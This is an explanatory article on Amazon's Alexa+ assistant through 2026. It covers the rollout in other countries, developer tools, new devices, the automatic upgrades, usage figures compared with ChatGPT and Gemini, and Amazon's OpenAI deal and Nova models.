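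Canada is the only country besides the US with a confirmed general release. It has the same three tiers, the paid one costs C$27.99 plus tax, and the assistant understands both English and French. Quintet (2026), in *Amazon Just Opened Alexa+ to All Canadians. Here's What's Changed*, lists restaurant bookings through OpenTable and travel planning through Tripadvisor and Fodor's. Uber rides, which Americans had been ordering through Alexa+ since 2025, were not yet available in Canada. Amazon has to arrange such partnerships country by country, so customers in a new country may not get every feature at launch.

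The German trial seems to have run longer than expected. According to the headline of *Alexa+ jetzt auch in Deutschland* (2026), Alexa+ would be free until 15 September, but Hüber still described it as in Early Access on 10 November. In Japan, Alexa+ will cost ¥3,000 a month after the trial, with no extra charge for Prime members, ケータイ Watch reported on launch day in *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026).

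### Tools for other companies, and Amazon Wallet

In its first year, Alexa+ could carry out tasks with only a few outside services. Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026), published on 23 July, introduced tools meant to increase that number.

The main change for service companies is that Alexa+ supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to other software. A company sets up an MCP server, a program that lists the commands its service accepts and what each one is for. Assistants that support the protocol can then use those commands, so a hotel site that has built a server for another chatbot can reuse it for Alexa+. Amazon's tool inspects the server, proposes a way to connect it, and produces a package that developers can try in a simulator.

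Amazon calls the finished service an add-on. With the original Alexa, people usually had to know a skill's name to open it. Amazon promises that Alexa+ will bring up an add-on when the customer needs it. This should solve one of the worst problems with skills, but it also gives Amazon a lot of influence over which company gets the business. If someone asks for a hotel and several booking sites have add-ons, Alexa+ has to put one of them first.

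Few users benefited from this in July, because the tools were in preview and Priceline, Lyft, Canva, Virgin Atlantic and the other companies Amazon named were not due to start building with MCP until later in the year.

Amazon Wallet lets customers pay these companies with a card already saved in their Amazon account. A customer can choose cinema seats in conversation and pay this way, without the cinema service having to build its own payment system for Alexa. Amazon said customers "now" have this option, but the companies it listed, including Fandango, Atom Tickets and Taskrabbit, were still planning to add it during 2026. Easier payment also makes Tuohy's request for a PIN more pressing, because anyone who can speak to an Echo may be able to start a purchase.

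Amazon gave makers of smart-home devices a separate toolkit that lets Alexa+ control functions it did not support before. In Amazon's example, a parent with a 30-cycle washing machine says a football shirt needs a deep clean but the label allows only cold water. Alexa+ picks a cold enzyme wash with an extra rinse and a slow spin, so the parent doesn't have to know the cycle exists. Bosch, Whirlpool, the robot vacuum maker iRobot and the lock maker Yale were among the first brands to sign up.

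### Tablets, a clock and a map of the house

On 8 October, Amazon announced three Alexa Tablets, with screens of about 8, 11 and 12 inches and prices from $229. According to *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets* (Keith, 2026), owners can hold a spoken conversation with Alexa+ without touching the tablet, and the home screen adapts to them. The tablets also run apps from the Google Play Store, including Gmail and Google Docs. The largest model takes a keyboard and a pen and can display several windows side by side, so a user could read a long plan from Alexa+ while writing an email. This suits the kind of work Amazon had in mind for the website.

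The other new devices are more specialised. On the day Alexa+ arrived in Japan, customers there could buy the Echo Time bedside clock and a new Echo Dot speaker to use with it. On the Echo Show 16, a feature called Alexa Home Map shows every connected device where it is in the house, which should help people who forget device names. Amazon also introduced two new Bee devices, a wearable and a magnetic phone attachment. It connected Bee to the Amazon store and, as Rausch had promised at CES, to Alexa+.

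Customers don't necessarily need Amazon hardware to use Alexa+. PPC Land reported in February that it was also built into Samsung televisions, BMW cars and Bosch coffee machines.

### Automatic upgrades, and how to leave

Amazon began automatically upgrading many Prime members to Alexa+ in mid-January, according to Android Authority's *Amazon users now have three ways to access Alexa Plus* (2026). Amazon told them that the upgrade "takes just a few minutes and won't require any action from you". Members could reverse the change afterwards but not refuse it in advance.

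Complaints soon filled threads on Reddit. "It's all the non-consent that's bothering me right now," wrote one user quoted in TechRadar's *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members*. Another did not want "an assistant with attitude". People also complained of slow replies, too many ads and the loss of a function that read Kindle books aloud. TechRepublic's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* found more mixed reactions. Some users called the new assistant more capable, and the article judged that the forced upgrade bothered people more than the faults did. Make Tech Easier's *Amazon’s Forcing Alexa Plus On Prime Members* objected that others had not been given the same choice as its writer, who had tried Alexa+ voluntarily, hated it and gone back.

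Reddit threads attract unhappy customers, so they can't show how common these complaints were. Some of the faults match what reviewers found in 2025, when Tuohy's coffee routine stopped responding to its usual command. A Canadian reader commenting on Quintet's article had a device called "white noise", which the original Alexa had been able to turn on. After an automatic upgrade, Alexa+ responded to "turn on white noise" by playing music of that name, however slowly the reader spoke. Another commenter on the same article was sorry to be losing Alexa+, joking that an Echo Dot was about to "become stupid again".

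Similar complaints continued into November. Martin Thalberg, who has several Echo devices at home, switched Alexa+ off after a week. He writes in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026) that Amazon had spoiled the things that used to work well, which for him were lights, timers, alarms, the shopping list and the radio. The Times reviewer, who used Alexa for much the same tasks, had also switched Alexa+ off in 2025.

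The voice is easier to fix because Alexa+ offers eight, including a more natural version of the original, as Consumer Reports found during the trial. Amazon later changed the introduction so that Alexa explains how to switch voices.

To return to the original Alexa, a user says "Alexa, exit Alexa+" to an Echo device. Amazon's *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription* also lists the command "End Alexa+", and Prime members can deactivate Alexa+ on the web as well. Paying subscribers should also cancel in their account settings, and they keep access until the end of the paid month. Going back does not restore everything. One user told Android Authority of being "flooded by ads" afterwards.

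The device also returns to the original Alexa with Follow-Up Mode on, so people leaving over privacy may also want to say "turn off Follow-Up Mode". Users can't turn off the free chat on Alexa.com and in the app, but they don't have to use it.

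## How Alexa+ compares with ChatGPT and Gemini at the end of 2026

By February 2026, the share of customers who had opted out of Alexa+ and gone back to the original Alexa was in the low single digits, according to Amazon's Daniel Rausch in *Alexa+, Amazon’s AI assistant, is now available to everyone in the U.S* (Perez, 2026). If the share was 3% and Alexa+ had 30 million customers, for example, about 900,000 people had switched back. The share excludes anyone who kept Alexa+ but stopped talking to it, and Amazon had only just begun upgrading Prime members automatically. The total number of people who use Alexa+ is much harder to estimate.

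### What the user figures count

The latest figure for Alexa+ alone is "tens of millions", which Amazon gave in January and Rausch repeated in February. In July, Amazon (2026) reported "hundreds of millions of customers now using new Alexa experiences" in its second-quarter results. Amazon (2026) used almost the same words in a device announcement on 28 October, without defining the phrase in either document.

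Alexa+ gained users between February and July because Amazon released it across the US and opened it in several other countries. But "new Alexa experiences" probably also includes Alexa for Shopping, the assistant in Amazon's store. In July, Amazon said more than 350 million shoppers had used that assistant in the previous 12 months, according to Retail Dive. The number had passed 400 million by the end of October, according to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026).

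Alexa for Shopping replaced the Rufus chatbot only in May, after most of those 12 months had passed, so the total must include people who used Rufus. Someone who asked Rufus one question in November 2025 would presumably be counted among the 400 million, even if they had never tried Alexa+.

The device figures aren't counts of people either. In January, Amazon said customers had bought over 600 million Alexa-enabled devices, a total that includes broken and discarded ones. But in Amazon's 2026 shareholder letter, Andy Jassy gave the same number for "active endpoints", which include cars, offices, Fire TV and Prime Video. A household with two Echos, a Fire TV stick and a car with Alexa might count as four.

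OpenAI said on 29 September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in total, most of them presumably on ChatGPT. Jassy had put ChatGPT's users at over 900 million in the shareholder letter. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said on 28 October that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier.

| Product | Latest figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ | Tens of millions (February 2026) | Customers, with no period given |
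| "New Alexa experiences" | Hundreds of millions (October 2026) | Customers of undefined products, with no period given |
| Alexa for Shopping | More than 400 million (October 2026) | Customers who used it at least once in 12 months |
| Alexa devices | More than 600 million (January 2026) | Devices bought |
| OpenAI, mainly ChatGPT | 1.2 billion (September 2026) | Weekly users |
| Gemini app | More than 1 billion (October 2026) | Monthly users |

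Someone who opens an app once a month counts in every monthly total but in only about one weekly total in four. ChatGPT's lead over Gemini is therefore larger than the gap between 1.2 billion and 1 billion, because ChatGPT's figure is weekly and Gemini's is monthly. A 12-month count, like the one for Alexa for Shopping, includes even less frequent users.

Amazon's figures give a very wide range for the number of Alexa+ users. If "tens of millions" were still right, Alexa+ would have less than a tenth as many users as OpenAI. If all the "hundreds of millions" used Alexa+ every week, it would have between a sixth and three-quarters as many. The lower end of the range is more likely, since the larger figure almost certainly includes people who only used the shopping assistant.

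### Visits to Alexa.com

Outside estimates of web traffic don't settle how popular Alexa.com is. According to *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) by Similarweb, a company that estimates visits to websites, ChatGPT's share of visits to generative AI sites fell from about 76% in June 2025 to roughly 53% in May 2026, while Gemini's rose from under 9% to 27–28%. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* (2026) gives similar Similarweb figures, with Claude at nearly 8%, DeepSeek at 4%, Grok at around 3%, and Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity each below 2%. The article doesn't name Alexa.com.

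These sites drew 9.5 billion visits a month over the year to May, up 70%, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (2026). The five largest chatbots in The Decoder's list account for about 95% of the traffic, so Alexa.com could have had a few per cent at most, and only if Similarweb includes it in the total. One per cent would be 95 million visits a month.

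In March 2026, Similarweb (2026) listed the closest competitors of alexa.com as NPAW, which analyses video audiences, Amperity, which organises customer data, and SurveyMonkey. These companies resemble rivals of Alexa Internet, the web-ranking company that used the address until 2022. Similarweb may have an outdated classification for the site and may not treat it as a chatbot.

Visits to the site would be a poor measure of overall Alexa+ use. Search Engine Journal points out that Similarweb's tracker counts visits to a web domain and does not count use of assistants built into other products, so questions asked through an Echo are left out. The estimates are more relevant to Amazon's goal of using Alexa.com to get people to use Alexa+ for longer tasks at a computer. ChatGPT and Gemini together receive about four-fifths of visits to AI sites, so Amazon has to change the habits of people who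 are used to going elsewhere.

### Twice the conversations, three times the purchases

Amazon has published more about how heavily people use Alexa+ than about how many people use it. When Alexa.com opened, Amazon reported "twice the conversations, three times the purchases, five times the recipe requests". In the shareholder letter, Jassy repeated the figures for conversations and purchases and added that customers were streaming 25% more music and using smart-home functions 50% more. He described the purchases as completed "on devices", which excludes most of what people buy from Amazon.

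Amazon's comparison is with the original Alexa, Eadicicco reported. In its announcements, Amazon doesn't specify which customers it compared, over what period, or what it counts as a conversation. The choice of customers matters because people in the Early Access trial had often joined a waiting list or bought a new Echo to get in, so they had probably already been talking to Alexa more than the average owner.

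In a hypothetical group of 1,000 Echo owners who average 10 conversations a week, 200 join Alexa+. Those 200 averaged 16 before joining, so the other 800 averaged 8.5. After joining, the 200 average 20, and the other 800 still average 8.5.

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ users with all owners before the switch | 20 ÷ 10 | 2 times as many |
| Alexa+ users with owners who didn't switch | 20 ÷ 8.5 | 2.35 times as many |
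| Alexa+ users with the same people before | 20 ÷ 16 | 1.25 times as many |
| All 1,000 owners, after and before | 10.8 ÷ 10 | 1.08 times as many |

All four results are correct, and a company could truthfully advertise the first as "twice the conversations". But the people who switched had only 25% more conversations with Alexa than they had before. They were already having 1.6 times as many as the average owner, which accounts for the rest of the difference (1.6 × 1.25 = 2). There is no evidence that Amazon calculated its figure this way, but its published material doesn't rule it out.

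Comparing people with their earlier selves is also imperfect, because some of the increase may come from novelty and some from failed requests. A person who has to ask three times for white noise might count as having three conversations.

Self-selection explains less of the later figures. From mid-January, Amazon upgraded many Prime members who had never asked for Alexa+. If enthusiasts had produced the whole increase, the multiple should have fallen as these customers joined. But Amazon still reported "two to three times more" in October, the same range that Tom's Guide's *I asked the VP of Alexa+ about Amazon's AI* (2026) gave in January. This is the best evidence that people talk to Alexa+ more. It would be stronger if Amazon had defined the product that the October figure covered and made clear that the figure was a new calculation.

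Because Amazon released Alexa+ in waves, it could produce a much better estimate by comparing customers who got it early with similar customers who were still waiting. Both groups would contain people who wanted the new assistant, so the difference between them would mostly be due to Alexa+.

The multiple for purchases also depends on a starting point that Amazon hasn't published. In the leaked 2018 figures, about 2% of owners had bought something by voice in seven months. If that share rose to 6% and each buyer bought as much as before, purchases would triple, but 94% of owners would still buy nothing by voice.

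The recipe figure may not be a rate per person. Perez describes it as fivefold growth in the feature, which could mean total requests. Access to Alexa+ grew from just over a million people in 2025 to tens of millions by the end of the year. If 2 million customers each asked for one recipe a week, and 20 million later each asked for one every two weeks, total requests would rise fivefold even though each person asked half as often.

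Amazon's shopping comparisons have the same weakness as the conversation figure. In July, Amazon said that US customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend over 40% more per order than those who don't. By October, Jassy was putting the figure at 50%, Constantin reports. People are more likely to want advice about a laptop than about toothpaste, so customers who use the assistant would place larger orders even if it had no effect on what they bought.

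Amazon is also selective about which usage figures it publishes. It promotes Alexa+ as an assistant that gets things done, but as of February it had not released figures for how many people used it to book a table or order a ride, Perez noted.

### What each assistant can do

In Sean Captain's January test, Alexa+ matched ChatGPT at summarising text but did worse at comparing shops and finding flights. Both products have changed a lot since. In early February, Perez listed Expedia among the services that work with Alexa+, so the flight result may have gone out of date within weeks, and OpenAI has since released several new models. The services and accounts each assistant can reach tend to change more slowly than the quality of its answers, so they are a better basis for comparison at the end of the year.

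Alexa+, ChatGPT and Gemini all have memory. Eadicicco reported that ChatGPT and Gemini could already use details from earlier conversations in January, when Panay was presenting memory as what would set Alexa apart. Amazon's advantage, if it has one, is the information Alexa+ can draw on, such as past orders and what a family tells a speaker in the kitchen. But on a shared speaker, Alexa+ has to work out whose preferences it is hearing, whereas a ChatGPT account usually has one user.

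The assistants overlap heavily in the bookings they can handle. Perez lists Expedia, Yelp and the home-repair service Angi as Alexa+ partners, in addition to those it already had in 2025. Google says that Gemini can find tickets to sporting events, book restaurants and call shops to check whether an item is in stock. The calls are useful when a small shop doesn't list its stock online.

Which assistant is better for shopping depends on where the customer wants to buy. Amazon has added more than 100 functions to Alexa for Shopping, according to Constantin. US customers can ask it to edit a gift registry, change delivery instructions, explain a charge or pause a recurring delivery. An outside chatbot would need access to the customer's Amazon account to do this. In Captain's test, ChatGPT was clearly better at comparing prices across several shops.

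Reviewers in 2025 liked Alexa+ best for controlling their homes, but Gemini can do that too. The calendar-invitation attack worked only because Gemini could already operate devices in the home. Google also began putting Gemini on its own home speakers in late 2025. Rausch told Tom's Guide that Alexa+ is easier because it has one wake word for everything, while some other assistants need different ones for different abilities. The single wake word is a convenience and doesn't add a function that rivals lack. ChatGPT relies more on other companies' systems for home control. Home Assistant users, for example, can control devices by connecting that software to OpenAI's models, but they have to set up the connection themselves.

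Amazon released the Echo Studio with Home Camera, one of its newest Echo devices, on 28 October for $249.99. Users can hold up a board game to have Alexa+ explain the rules, or a cereal box to reorder the cereal. People can also ask ChatGPT or Gemini about an object by pointing a phone at it. The main difference is that the Echo is already in the room and can place the order.

All three can read uploaded documents. Alexa.com is convenient for a school letter because it can add the dates directly to the calendar on the family's Echo Show. Gemini is more convenient for someone who keeps email, appointments and files with Google, because it connects to those services.

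Alexa+ is weakest at coding and long research projects, for which Amazon sells separate products. Amazon's coding assistant, Kiro, gained an iPhone app in the second quarter, and Amazon Quick searches a company's email, files and office software and carries out tasks in them. OpenAI and Google include coding and research tools in their chatbot subscriptions, so a student or programmer who wants one assistant for both has little reason to choose Alexa+, even if it costs nothing extra with their Prime membership.

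### Does Amazon need the best model?

Jassy's forecast on Amazon's third-quarter earnings call suggests that Panay's plan to rely on context rather than the most advanced model could work. Jassy expects that within two to three years, six to eight models will be able to handle at least 95% of the work people give them, with different ones ahead in coding, speed or cost (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). If he is right, a slightly better model won't set an assistant apart much, and the company with the most useful information and the most devices in people's homes will have the advantage.

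Jassy was talking about Amazon's cloud business, which sells access to many models and benefits if no single one dominates. His prediction may still be correct, but that outcome would help Amazon's rivals as much as Amazon. Google has speakers, phones, email and maps. Apple has the iPhone, and announced in January that its new Siri would run partly on Google's Gemini models. Apple first announced that version of Siri in 2024 and had not released it when Panay spoke. Like Amazon, Apple relies partly on another company's model and uses its own devices for context.

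Panay's two examples from home show that the usefulness of each company's data depends on the task. Amazon has a record of the dog harness size a customer last ordered, which helps Alexa+ suggest a new one. For finding restaurants a family hasn't tried, it helps to know where they have eaten. Google may have booking confirmations in Gmail and, if the family allows it, a record of their visits in Maps. Amazon has bookings made through Alexa+ and whatever the family has told it or linked to it. Google could well do better at the restaurant task, which Panay used to show what makes Alexa different.

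Amazon is also at a disadvantage outside the home, since most people carry a phone made by Apple or one that runs Google's software. That helps explain why Rausch is so interested in glasses and Bee's wearable devices. He told Tom's Guide that having more places to use an assistant is "by definition better". The Alexa+ phone app and website partly make up for this disadvantage, but people have to open them deliberately.

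A better model would still help with the harder requests. Alexa+ gave Tuohy the wrong date for her restaurant booking because it failed at simple reasoning, and more information about her household wouldn't have fixed that.

Amazon can buy strong models from other companies instead of building its own, but running them quickly and cheaply enough is hard. Its engineers switched off step-by-step reasoning in Alexa+ to save time, whereas ChatGPT users will often accept a delay for a better answer. Alexa.com could offer a slower mode for difficult questions, since its users are already reading a screen, but it didn't have one at launch.

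### Meta's shopping agent and Amazon's store

Amazon's strongest source of context is its store, and in September 2026 it blocked Muse, a competing AI agent made by Meta, from the site. About a month later, Jassy told analysts that few customers do much shopping through outside agents because the experience is "still not great, nor more convenient" than going directly to a retailer. He argued that Alexa for Shopping already has a customer's past purchases, address and payment details, and that it would become the main agent people use to shop on Amazon.

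He is probably right about a repeat order of dog food. The customer has nothing to set up, and the assistant can find the exact product. But an outside agent can't become convenient on a site that blocks it, so Amazon is partly responsible for its poor performance there. Meta says shopping is already the most common use of Muse. Meta is promoting the product, but its claim is some evidence that people want an agent that isn't tied to one shop. Jassy said Amazon expects to work with such agents eventually.

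Amazon also has advertising to protect, because customers who let software browse for them may never see the sponsored products that sellers pay for. Its advertising revenue grew 11% in the third quarter, below analysts' forecasts and down from 26% in the second. The timing of Prime Day is a simpler explanation for the slowdown than early damage from outside agents, which Jassy denied. The sale took place in the second quarter in most large countries in 2026, but entirely in the third quarter in 2025, according to Amazon's third-quarter results (2026). That would have moved some advertising revenue from the third quarter to the second. Jassy expects growth to return to the high teens over the holidays, and those results should make the cause clearer.

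### The deal with OpenAI

At the end of February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion and paying the rest if certain conditions were met. OpenAI agreed to develop customised models that Amazon's engineers could use in consumer products. The talks before the deal had included the possibility of using OpenAI's models in Alexa.

Amazon's accounts are consistent with an investment of this size. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $39.8 billion on acquisitions, stakes in private companies and similar items, up from $1.7 billion a year earlier. The published total doesn't show how much went to OpenAI.

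OpenAI is also a very large customer of Amazon's cloud business, and Jassy put OpenAI's recent commitment at over $100 billion. According to first-quarter results from Amazon (2026), OpenAI has agreed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chips, with deliveries increasing from 2027. Chips on that scale need roughly the electricity output of two large nuclear reactors. The companies signed a further cloud agreement in the third quarter.

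None of this shows that Alexa+ uses OpenAI's models. When Amazon describes how the assistant works, it names its own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. In its results announcements, it lists OpenAI's models, including GPT-6 Astra, as products for Bedrock's customers. Since Alexa+ also gets its models through Bedrock, Amazon could add OpenAI's without rebuilding the assistant, and users might not notice.

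When someone plans a holiday with ChatGPT instead of Alexa+, Amazon may lose a sale or an advertisement, but because of the deal, OpenAI may be paying Amazon for the computing. Amazon's stakes in AI companies can be worth even more. In the second quarter it recorded $53.4 billion of income outside its normal operations, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. The cloud business earned $17.8 billion of the company's $28.1 billion operating profit in the third quarter. Amazon can therefore do very well from AI even if Alexa+ stays far behind its rivals.

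### Amazon's own models

Alexa+ uses Amazon's own Nova models as well as outside ones. Amazon says Nova handled most Alexa+ conversations in the weeks before the 2025 launch event.

In a hypothetical example, a strong model completes 90 of 100 tasks at $1 an attempt, and a cheap one completes 60 at 10 cents an attempt. Each completed task costs about $1.11 with the strong model and 17 cents with the cheap one. The cheap model is a good choice when software can check its results and pass the failures to a stronger model. It is a worse choice for tasks like reserving a table for dinner, where the customer may be the first to discover a mistake.

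Amazon may also save money on hardware. Bedrock runs mostly on Amazon's own Trainium chips, according to the company's shareholder letter, and Jassy expects this to cost less than using other companies' chips. The savings could extend to Alexa+ whether an answer comes from Nova or Claude.
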